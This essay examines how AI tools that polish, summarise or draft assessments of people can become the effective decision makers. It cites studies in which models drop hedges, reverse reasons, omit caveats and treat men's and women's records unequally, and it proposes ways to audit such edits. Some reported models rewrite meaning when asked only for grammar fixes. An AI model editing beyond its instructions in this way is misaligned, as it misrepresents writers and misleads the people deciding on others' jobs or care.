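# When an AI assistant that edits human work becomes the real decision maker

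## What it would mean for an editor to be the decision maker

Organisations make many decisions about people through written judgments. A manager assesses a candidate, a teacher comments on an essay, or a judge gives reasons for a ruling, and someone's job, grade or case depends on the text. The writers now often get help from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These can correct or rephrase a paragraph, condense a thick file to a page, or write the first draft. A person still signs the text, but may no longer be the one making the decision.

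Employers have quickly adopted the practice. JPMorgan Chase lets its managers use AI to help write performance reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025), and managers elsewhere do so whether or not their employers approve. In *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews*, Dellarocas (2026) complains that most companies use generative AI only to produce polished versions of the traditional narrative review faster.

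Here, the *signer* is the person who signs a decision and is formally responsible for it. The *outcome* is the result that affects someone, such as an offer, a grade or a ruling.

### A hesitation disappears

Suppose a manager is assessing a colleague who has applied to lead a team. The manager writes, "I think she could probably lead a team, though I have only seen her run two small projects." The sentence is clumsy, so the manager asks an AI assistant to polish it. The assistant returns, "Having run two small projects, she is ready to lead a team." This reads better, and the manager submits it. The hiring committee finds her and another finalist very close, notes that her manager calls her ready, and picks her. The chair signs the offer. Nobody involved knows that the committee would have hired the other finalist if it had read the original sentence.

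The polished version keeps every fact about the candidate, including the two small projects. But it presents the projects as proof, while the original uses them to limit what the manager can vouch for. This is a *meaning change*, a difference in what a text claims, how firmly, or for what reasons, rather than in style.

The case is invented, but there is evidence for its main steps. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, either as paraphrases or for newspaper readers or patients. When a scientific sentence was tentative, four of the five models made it more certain between half and three-quarters of the time. For tentative radiology sentences, the figure was 25 to 30%. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may slip into familiar phrasing for general scientific claims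 because their training data contains many of them, but it contains nothing about the particular patient. If that is right, an assessment of a job candidate probably behaves more like a radiology report, and the manager's doubt had roughly a one-in-four chance of being lost. This is a guess, since the experiment included no hiring texts. Asking the models to preserve certainty helped only partly. About 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed it, though increases and decreases were now roughly balanced.

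Expressing doubt can lower readers' ratings. In *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, 305 professors each read one version of a recommendation letter, and the versions differed in one passage. When the letter writer was unsure that the applicant could become one of the best researchers, the professors rated the applicant's research competence at 3.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.78 when the writer gave a plain endorsement. A committee that had an AI system read its files would not avoid this effect. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers added hedges to confidently worded versions of 504 papers, and all three AI reviewers in that test gave lower scores.

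### Where the help comes in

An *edit* is an AI change to text that a person has already written. Edits run from proofreading, which corrects spelling and grammar, to rewriting, which recasts whole sentences, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, observed that people tend to make self-contained edits that preserve meaning, while language models scatter their changes and often alter the meaning notably. They trained a model to offer sentence-level suggestions that a writer can accept or reject one by one, which is a fair description of how proofreading should work. The manager in the story got a whole new sentence to accept or reject. Asking only for polish, as the manager did, may not prevent changes of meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in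 *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found such changes even when they asked models only for grammar corrections.

A *summary* is a shorter AI account of material that a person then relies on. It comes in later, between the file and its reader. If the committee had received a dozen assessments and asked for a one-page summary of each finalist, the manager's doubt could have remained in the original assessment without anyone on the committee seeing it.

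American medical schools provide an extreme human example of this. A school's letter about a student applying for hospital training sometimes includes a one-word overall rating, such as "outstanding" or "excellent". In *Impact of the final adjective in the Medical Student Performance Evaluation*, Ward, Palazzi and colleagues (2018) showed pairs of mock letters to 56 faculty members who had served on selection committees. When the letters had no rating, 82.1% of the readers preferred the student with the stronger narrative. When the stronger narrative came with the weaker rating, only 42.9% did. The rating, together with a note on the class rank it stood for, outweighed the narrative for most readers.

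With a *draft*, the AI writes first and a person then revises or approves the text. The manager would type in a few notes and receive a finished assessment. Because the AI writes before the person has put any judgment into words, the natural worry is *anchoring*, the pull of a first number or text on a later judgment. People do correct drafts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who revised AI-written texts reported fixing factual content in about 31% of the documents. One changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call", an error that is easy to catch because the writer knows which app they used. It is probably much harder for a writer to notice that a draft leaves out a doubt they have not yet put into words.

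### Three tests of who decided

On the face of it the chair decided, and not only as a formality, because the chair signed. Someone who loses a job needs to be able to question a person who has the power to reverse the result and something to lose if it was wrong. Software has neither. It is also easy to establish who signed, without running an experiment. And if influence were enough to shift responsibility, every signer with an assistant would have an excuse.

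The weakness is that people can sign what they have not considered. Courts have sometimes looked beyond the signature. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court held an order invalid despite the Secretary of Agriculture's formal authority to issue it, because the Secretary had not given the full hearing that the statute required.

A different test is *counterfactual influence*, the difference between the outcome with the AI's contribution and the outcome without it. The best argument for this test is that it is based on what happened to people. The other finalist lost a job because of an edit, no matter whose name is on the offer letter. Researchers can also run this test by giving versions of a text with and without the AI's edits to comparable committees.

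The answer may depend on what "without the AI" means. It could mean the manager's raw sentence, the sentence the manager would have written after ten more minutes of work (which might also have lost its "probably"), or a colleague's edit.

Committees also disagree without AI. *Human noise* is how often two people judging the same case without AI reach different outcomes, and it can be large. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, 10 of the 56 readers preferred the weaker narrative even when there was no misleading rating. At that split, two readers picked at random would disagree about three times in ten (assuming the two pairs of letters were equally hard to rank). In *A novel faculty development tool for writing a letter of recommendation*, evaluators of the same letters agreed well on which stock phrases appeared, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but reached only 0.28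 on the applicant's abilities. So if one committee reads raw assessments, another reads polished ones, and they differ on three candidates in ten, the AI may have had no effect. Nobody can rerun a single real decision, so in practice the test gives a rate over many cases. We can reach a verdict on the case in the story only because of what the story supposes.

One can also ask who set the criteria and selected the facts, since much of the decision is made before anyone chooses. Whoever decided that readiness to lead was what counted, and which projects to mention, had already narrowed the answer. Choosing between the two finalists as described may do little more than confirm it.

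Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that when managers take advice from a commercial AI system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs, the system can come to make the decisions in effect, while the managers still sign off on them. The criteria may also come from outside the organisation. Park compared an open language model before and after its developer trained it towards values such as safety and honesty, and the training changed which stakeholders the model favoured when it had to rank them. The drawback of identifying the decision maker by who set the criteria is that different criteria would sometimes have led to the same hire.

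Applied to the manager's sentence, the tests disagree. By signature, the chair decided. By counterfactual influence, the edit did. By criteria and facts, people did: the committee settled what it was looking for, the manager chose which projects to mention, and the AI added nothing to either. (One could object that the manager's own confidence was a fact too, perhaps the most useful one in the file. Then the third answer is mixed.)

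Small changes to the story would again change the answers. The same edit would not have affected the decision if the candidate had been far ahead of the other finalist. If the AI had drafted the whole assessment from performance data, it would have chosen which facts to include, even if the committee was going to hire her anyway.

The signature test will always be useful because an appeal needs a named person. But it is the weakest of the three tests for finding out whether signers still decide, because it always counts the signer as the decision maker.

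### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

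Their explanation is information. In their model a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates, and some of them are bad enough that choosing blind is worse than doing nothing. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, which depends on how much effort she puts in. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. Here *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. She accepts his proposal, since it beats doing nothing and she has no grounds for preferring anything else. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

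*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The second term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real but not formal authority, which arise with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the boss is informed in a fifth of cases and the subordinate always has a proposal, the subordinate in effect decides the other four-fifths, even though the boss could overrule him every time.

In the model, the boss puts more effort into checking until the burden of a little more equals (1 − *αe*)*B*. That quantity shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and closer to her in aims, so a good subordinate gets less scrutiny. This result is awkward for AI assistance, because as the tool improves, a sensible signer reads its output less closely and gradually loses real authority. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also reduce scrutiny. A boss with many subordinates learns less about each proposal, and one with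 a short deadline makes a cursory check or, if she trusts the subordinate enough, none. A committee that must review forty files in one afternoon faces both overload and urgency.

In the hiring story, the committee is the uninformed boss. It can reject the manager's assessment, but nothing in the polished sentence gives it a reason to. The manager had seen the original sentence and watched the candidate work, and so had grounds to object, but approved the new sentence anyway. This looks more like *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The two failures need different remedies, because showing the original sentence would help the committee but not the manager, who had already seen it.

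The economic model fits an AI editor imperfectly because its subordinate has interests of his own, such as a career or an easier life, and makes recommendations that serve them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) keeps that feature and proposes to model both human and robot as strategic actors. But the algebra requires only that *α* be less than 1, and an editor that consistently favours confident prose can meet that condition without acting strategically.

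An uninformed boss can sometimes still protect herself. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals would leave her worse off than doing nothing, and the subordinate can prove what he knows, she can withhold approval until he has ruled those proposals out. A signer can likewise refuse to sign until shown the original text. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar condition for research teams: human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation. Otherwise approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may be blamed for something they could not control.

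### Why influence is not yet a takeover

People often change one another's decisions. Judges rely on law clerks, and committees listen to referees. In the two field experiments of *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, expert evaluators of research proposals revised their own scores after seeing those of other experts, and lower scores had an especially strong effect. People also change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. When Belem and colleagues applied their measure to news items that people had written about the same scientific findings, 23.9% differed from the source in certainty, compared with 44 to 75% of the models' news versions. They caution that this was not a controlled comparison, since the journalists may have known more than the one sentence. Still, a human editor could easily have dropped the "probably" in the manager's case.

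Influence can also improve a decision. *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* examined 624 real letters for 174 applicants and found more hedging and faint praise in the letters for women, even after controlling for publications and other signs of achievement. Professors who rated letters for the study marked down hedged ones for men and women alike, so the extra hedges put women at a disadvantage. An AI editor that stripped the hedges from every letter would have removed some of that disadvantage, but also every warning that an applicant deserved. Whether the polished sentence in the story led to a better hire depends on whether the manager was a shrewd judge or just a timid writer, and the size of the editor's counterfactual influence doesn't show which.

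It makes sense to speak of a takeover when AI help changes outcomes more than human noise would and the signer lacks the grounds, or the practical chance, to notice and object. If the manager had compared the two sentences, thought it over, and concluded that the doubt was only habit and the candidate really was ready, the committee would still have read the same words and hired the same person. The edit would have had the same counterfactual influence, but the judgment would have been the manager's own.

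## Checking whether an AI edit changed what the person said

The manager in the story could have caught the problem by reading the original and edited sentences side by side. An organisation can do the same with a sample of its edited assessments if it keeps the originals. It makes sense to run this test first because it doesn't require a second committee or waiting for outcomes. The test can show how often decision makers read something the writer didn't say, but not whether an edit changed a decision.

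### Distance between embeddings

The quickest method needs no human readers. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a language model computes from a piece of text. Training arranges the numbers so that texts with similar wording and subject matter get similar lists. To compare a draft with its edited version, a program treats the two lists as arrows *u* and *v* and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

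(*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts score much lower.

Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings in their largest experiment. They started with 86 newspaper-style opinion essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert commented on each essay, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku under five instructions: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, finish it from the first paragraph alone, or expand on its ideas. In the main analysis, the models also received the expert's comments. This design allows each model's version to be compared with the student's own revision of the same draft.

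The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, all in roughly the same direction, into a region where no student's essay lay. Instructions to finish or expand an essay produced the largest shifts, as one would expect, since they ask for new content. The models also changed the vocabulary more than the students did. On a measure of how much two texts' word frequencies differ, where 0 means no difference, the students' revisions clustered between 0.2 and 0.3. For general revisions, Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7. All three models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% in these revisions.

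All these changes could be stylistic. An essay that loses its "I"s and gains adjectives will move even if it argues the same thing. Work on stronger models gives this explanation some support. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three shifted 13 stylistic features in the same direction, for example by using longer words and fewer first-person pronouns. Yet the average similarity between original and rewrite stayed between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen concludes that the rewriting mostly changed form rather than content.

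I would not lean on that conclusion, because a high similarity score is poor evidence that meaning survived.

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used a standard embedding model to measure how similar several sentences were to "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored only 0.78. A reversal is even harder to detect in longer sentences. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding, which differ only in the words "very well", have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises it to 0.98. Van Nuenen's own results also give some reason for caution, since the rewritten stories contained fewer causal connectives, such as "because", and the reasons in an assessment or a ruling are part of its meaning.

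Better training helps embeddings detect reversals. Truong and colleagues retrained their model on negated and hedged sentences, and the "hoax" score fell to 0.39. But their training data treats hedged and plain sentences as matches, such as "I will probably go to school" and "I will go to school", so this training is poorly suited to detecting when an edit removes "probably". Embeddings are still useful for deciding which edits to read first, since a large shift at least shows that a lot of text changed.

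### Which side the text takes

*Stance classification* sorts texts by the position they take on a question, typically for, against or neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues used it in their second study, in which 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five of them, chosen at random, wrote without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay's stance. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the AI than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them.

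The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants chose how much to use it. Of the 55, 28 were light users, who had the model generate less than 40% of their text, and 12 of these refused to have it write any of the essay. The researchers sorted people into the two groups before analysing the results, which stopped them from picking a convenient cut-off but didn't make the groups comparable. Someone with no firm view about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway.

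The randomised comparison is between all 55 people with access and the 45 without it. If light users were neutral exactly as often as the control group, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%. An increase of that size could easily be due to chance in a study this small.

The result also may not reflect a change in what people said. The questionnaire before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not money and happiness, so there is no earlier opinion to show whether a neutral essay misrepresented its writer or reported their view accurately. Asking everyone for a one-line answer before they started would have helped settle this. An employer could likewise ask managers to record a rating before they open the assistant.

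Light use could also put the model's wording into an essay. One light user pasted in a draft that began by asking whether the saying "Money can't buy happiness" is "truly factual". The model suggested a new two-sentence opening, and the final essay contains both sentences word for word.

Classifiers also make mistakes. *Stance Drift* (2026) tested whether models preserve a position when they help to communicate it, and found that they often failed and that changing the prompt helped only partly. In the intermediate arguments, models mishandled negation and mistook a cautiously worded argument in favour for one against. These errors could occur when a model wrote the argument or when a model extracted the position from it. A check that uses a model as its classifier may therefore report a reversal that never happened, most likely when the writer is cautious. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information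 Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) describes a system that causes such errors deliberately, rewording posts so that the classifier's label changes while the content stays the same.

Even a perfect classifier would have missed the edit in the hiring story, because "she could probably lead a team" and "she is ready to lead a team" both favour the candidate.

### Comparing claim by claim

A more detailed method is to list the claims in each version and compare four things: the conclusion, how firmly the text states it, the conditions attached to it, and the reasons for it. An example from Abdulhai and colleagues shows what this can catch. One student ended an essay by doubting that America was ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku was told to revise for grammar and returned the following passage.

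| | Student's draft | After the grammar edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | America "is not ready" | America "is not ready" | None |
| Firmness | "perhaps" | No hedge | Firmer |
| Conditions | "At this time" | "At this time" and "until we can implement them efficiently" | Condition added |
| Reason | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Reversed |
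| Tension during the transition | "lingering" | The transition will "last until production costs are reduced" | New claim about costs |

A stance classifier would probably detect no change here, because the conclusion survives. But almost everything that supported or qualified it is different, even though the student's sentences were already grammatical. The reversed reason is the worst change. In the edited version, America isn't ready because the drawbacks are *not* greater than the benefits. The added condition is more debatable. "At this time" already implies that America might be ready later, so a lenient reader could call the addition an elaboration. But the new clause also specifies what would make the country ready, and it presupposes that the cars have advantages to "reap".

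This is a single passage that the researchers chose as an illustration. They write that models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, even when asked for grammar edits or minimal edits, but they support this with examples rather than a count. They could have counted these changes by comparing all 86 essays with their edited versions, claim by claim.

The people comparing the versions should not know which is the original, or they may find the changes they expect. Belem and colleagues handled this by labelling the texts A and B in random order and asking which one expressed more certainty, on a five-point scale. Their 129 readers often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports similar trouble with the broader question of whether a rewrite preserves meaning. One common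 change in that study was from "30%" to "roughly 30%", even though the model was instructed to keep the meaning. This change makes the claim harder to prove wrong, though some readers will consider it a matter of style.

One reader is not enough for each pair of original and edited texts. Adding pairs edited by a human copy editor, and pairs with only cosmetic changes, helps show how often readers report a meaning change when there is none. Even when the labels are hidden, practised readers can often recognise AI polish.

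An AI judge is cheaper and can be good enough for single sentences. Belem and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini about each pair twice, with the order swapped. Its answers correlated with the readers' consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average individual reader. Whole documents are harder to judge. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found that generic similarity measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in a more careful score, which their program computes by first splitting a document into its parts. It splits a recipe into ingredients, steps and tips, so that a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter counts heavily and reordering the ingredient list doesn't count at all. An assessment can similarly be split into a list of claims. Together, these results suggest giving an AI judge one pair of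 claims at a time.

Comparing the versions claim by claim can miss changes of emphasis, such as moving a reservation from the first line to the last. Blind readers also can't know what the writer meant, so when they flag a change, the natural next step is to show the writer both versions and ask which one they would sign.

### How much to make of the essay study

The students who revised their essays had an expert's comments to act on, including comments about their claims and evidence. Their revisions are therefore not a baseline of pure proofreading. For general revisions this makes the contrast more striking, because the students had an invitation to change their content and still changed less than the models did. (They may also have been saving effort, and a small revision isn't always a faithful one.)

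The comments weaken the finding about grammar edits, because a model instructed to revise for grammar but also given comments asking for better evidence has two conflicting jobs. When Abdulhai and colleagues ran the test without the comments, the average shift from grammar edits fell by about two-thirds on one of their embedding measures, from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. Their "minimal" instruction was also to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, with no request to leave anything alone. The study is good evidence that ordinary requests for revision change essays a great deal, but much weaker evidence about careful proofreading.

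Another objection is that all three models were small and cheap. Larger models do better in some tests, but not consistently. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite scientific findings as news, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 74.8% of them and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 55.7%. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than the smallest model in its family. But GPT-5.4 raised certainty in only 15.1% of cases, so most of its changes made claims weaker. An employer that switched models could go from overconfident assessments to overcautious ones without anyone intending it.

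Errors build up when an AI edits a text repeatedly. Laban and colleagues had 19 models repeatedly edit a document and then undo the edit, so a perfect model would have ended with the original. After 20 steps the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted a quarter of the content on average. The tasks were demanding, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging it again, so the figure doesn't apply to polishing a paragraph. But Belem and colleagues saw a build-up in simple paraphrasing too. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. If a manager polishes an assessment with AI and the personnel department polishes it again, the manager's first version is the one to compare with the final text.

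Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the exact rates may be out of date. But greater ability alone probably won't solve the problem. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested how models fix bugs in code. GPT-5.5 repaired most of the programs but made over four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7.

### Instructions and interfaces that limit edits

More specific instructions reduce unwanted edits. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested this on essays by learners of English. When they simply asked Claude Opus 4.6 to fix all grammar and spelling errors, 57.6% of its edits matched human annotators' corrections, and it fixed 51.1% of the errors the annotators had marked. When they told it to make minimal, precise edits and not to paraphrase, the share of matching edits rose to 70.2%, but the share of errors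 fixed fell to 30.7%. With eight worked examples added, 66.1% of its edits matched and it fixed 40.6% of the errors.

For an assessment that affects someone's job, this is usually a good trade, because leaving a comma error uncorrected does less harm than deleting a "probably". But the scores don't show how many meaning changes the stricter instruction prevented, since they count a needless synonym the same as a deleted hedge.

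Sending more text at once also made the models more conservative. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 33.8% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time, and 50.5% when it received 120 together. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes another method, in which the model corrects the same text several times and a program keeps only the edits that appear in most versions. This should remove edits that the model makes only occasionally, but if it nearly always deletes "perhaps", the program would keep that deletion.

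In the tests by Belem and colleagues, telling models to preserve meaning made changes of certainty rarer, but the remaining changes still tended towards greater certainty. Only the explicit instruction about certainty removed that tendency. Van Nuenen found that asking models to preserve the author's voice cut stylistic changes by 32% without altering their direction. That instruction was better at stopping models from adding things than from removing them. If models treat hedges as they treated pronouns and contractions in the stories in that study, asking them to respect the writer's voice will do little to protect the hedges.

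Interfaces can also limit edits. The assistant in *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) had instructions to change the smallest possible span of text, and in some versions it could decide that no change was necessary. It could also leave a comment instead of replacing the words. This seems the right choice for a hedge, because the assistant can ask whether the writer means "probably", and the writer has to answer. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes a writing tool that shows the original on the left and highlights the proposed changes on the right, and the writer can alter a suggestion before accepting it.

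A side-by-side view only helps a writer who reads it carefully. But TreeWriter also archives every accepted revision, so a colleague or an auditor can compare the versions later. Many people instead polish text by pasting it into a chatbot and copying back the result, which may leave their employer with no record of the original sentence.

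## Checking what an AI summary left out or recast

Most sentences in an edited paragraph have a counterpart in the original, so anyone with both versions can compare them line by line. A summary has to leave out most of its source. Its readers usually want it because they have no time for the source, so few of them will go back to look for what is missing, and nothing in the summary will prompt them to. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omission leaves no passage to inspect, and that a factually correct summary can still lack a condition or qualification that mattered. Anyone checking a summary therefore has to start from the source.

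### How true sentences can mislead

Suppose the hiring committee asks an AI system for a page on each finalist. The summary for the manager's candidate omits that a colleague took over the harder of her two projects for its last month. It also changes the emphasis, or *framing*, by opening with a client's thanks and mentioning "some early delays" near the end, although the file gives the thanks one line and a missed deadline two paragraphs. "She kept both projects within budget" becomes "She manages budgets well", an *overgeneralisation* that turns two events into a trait. The summary also drops the manager's uncertainty by changing "could probably lead a team" to "ready to lead a team".

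Someone could defend most of these sentences by pointing to a line in the file, so checking a summary for invented facts isn't enough.

AI summaries may be especially likely to drop informal expressions of doubt. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), researchers used AI to shorten transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Conversational hedges tended to disappear, while formal ones held steady or became slightly more common. A manager's "I think" and "probably" are closer to the conversational kind, so a summary may drop them too.

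### Counting which facts survive

Before reading the summary, the reviewer lists the facts in the source that bear on the decision, because a reader who knows what the summary contains will tend to think those facts were the important ones. The reviewer marks each fact as favourable or unfavourable to the person being assessed, then compares the share of favourable facts that the summary kept with the share of unfavourable ones. Next, the reviewer changes only the person's group in the source, for example by replacing "she" with "he", has the AI summarise it again, and repeats the comparison. This works equally well for an interview summary that goes to a hiring manager or a case summary that goes to a judge, provided somebody has kept the source.

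Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Facts in the file | Kept when the file is about a woman | Kept when the file is about a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Unfavourable | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 14 |

The file is evenly balanced, and so is the man's summary, but 64% of the facts in the woman's summary are favourable. Both summaries keep 14 of the 20 facts, so a score for overall completeness would not show this difference.

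One file proves little, because if the AI had dropped six of the woman's 20 facts at random, a gap of 9 against 5 or larger, in either direction, would still appear about one time in seven. A reviewer needs to add up the counts over many files. Models also summarize the same text differently from run to run, so the reviewer should run each version several times and check whether the gap between the woman's and the man's summaries exceeds the variation between runs of the same version.

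The facts also differ in importance. A record of harassment should outweigh five complaints about late paperwork. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system for hospital records that separately judges whether a fact belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. It grades coverage as absent, indirect or direct, which is a sensible way to score a phrase like "some early delays". The system learns what belongs from clinicians' past summaries. This saves a lot of work, but if clinicians habitually left something out, the system will learn to treat it as unimportant.

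Caveats need particular attention. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the facts in company filings into headline results, context (such as caveats and comparisons) and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the AI summaries. A reviewer should therefore note when a favourable fact survives without the caveat that qualified it, because that fact would still be counted as preserved in a simple tally.

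*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) had models summarise texts that balanced good and bad points and were identical except for the demographic details. It then masked the words that revealed the person's group and had a model make a decision from each summary. Any consistent difference between groups in those decisions must come from which facts the summaries include or how they word them. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) instead left people's life stories unchanged and compared summaries produced with and without the narrator's group stated in the instructions. An organisation that puts such details in its prompts could use this design to find out whether it should stop.

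Automating the search for omissions is hard to do well. Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source and measure how much the summary depends on it. After they corrected for the effect of rewording the fact, their method scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For now, a person or an AI judge has to check the summary for each fact in turn.

### Conclusions that become broader and firmer

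A summary can include a finding but state it more broadly than the source did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of research from ten language models. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: claims about people or things in general rather than those in the study, results in the present tense rather than the past, and recommendations. One of the studies summarized was a trial which found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses and duration, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the trial's conclusion.

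Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for summaries, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's contained one. The Claude models did better, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained a broad conclusion, twice as many as the abstracts, so the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the model avoids overgeneralizing.

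Asking for accuracy often backfired. When the prompt told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the number of DeepSeek summaries with broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, though with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 31 to 24. There is no reliable technical fix either. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions when they used the models' least random setting, which they recommend for important work. But when Belem and colleagues used a similar setting in their rewriting tests, changes in certainty became 9 to 20% more common, mostly because models made more claims firmer. Because results vary this much, an organisation has to test its own model with its own instructions.

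Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that abstracts are deliberately cautious, so a study that uses them as the standard will score any broader wording as an error. The objection is partly right. In one of the study's examples, the original says coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats and the summary says it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would act differently because of the change in tense. The dulaglutide summary is much worse, but the study counts each once. The rates are best read as a measure of how often the wording became broader, and only some of those cases would mislead anyone.

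A change of tense can matter more in decisions about people than it does in science. If a summary turns "She missed two deadlines last spring" into "She misses deadlines," it presents two events that may have had a cause as a character trait.

The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. Belem and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones, including small versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on tasks that included summarising. Across 500 whole abstracts, between 15 and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease. In whole radiology reports, only 2 to 5% of statements changed. Belem and colleagues checked their AI judge against human readers for single sentences, but haven't yet done so for whole documents. These rates cover only claims that still had a counterpart in the output, so they don't count doubtful claims that a summary dropped altogether.

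### The same record about a man and a woman

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran the gender comparison on real records from a London local authority, where social workers had written short descriptions of older people's needs. Rickman used an AI model to reverse the gender in each one, then discarded pairs that no longer matched in length or that described something sex-specific, such as a mastectomy, which left 617 pairs. Rickman then had both versions summarised by two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019.

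Llama 3 treated men and women alike on every measure, but Gemma used about 5% more words related to physical health and 8% more related to mental health in the men's summaries. "Complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. From one pair of records, Gemma described an 84-year-old man with a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman's summary read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Another man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the matching woman had "health complications".

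These differences came mostly from the model omitting women's problems, not from inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented ones across all the summaries.

Gemma's summaries were also more positive in tone about women. Councils allocate care according to need, so a positive summary could lead them to deny a woman support. In a job assessment, leaving out the same problems might help her. Whether a summary is favourable therefore depends on the decision it informs, which a general-purpose sentiment score doesn't take into account. A reviewer who measured only tone might wrongly conclude that the model favoured women. Sentiment scores can also be biased. Rickman rejected one tool because it scored the original records differently when only the gender changed.

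The average differences are much smaller than the examples suggest, and both 2024 models were small. Rickman did not test whether social workers would have allocated care differently. The strongest lesson is that a buyer can learn little about one model from a clean result for another, because two models from the same year behaved so differently on the same records.

### Whether readers choose differently

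Lee and colleagues tested whether summaries change decisions, though the decision makers were language models. The models read either a filing or a summary of it by GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the news was good, neutral or bad for investors. The summary led to a different judgment than the full filing in 31.5% of cases, while rereading the full filing changed the judgment in only 7.0%.

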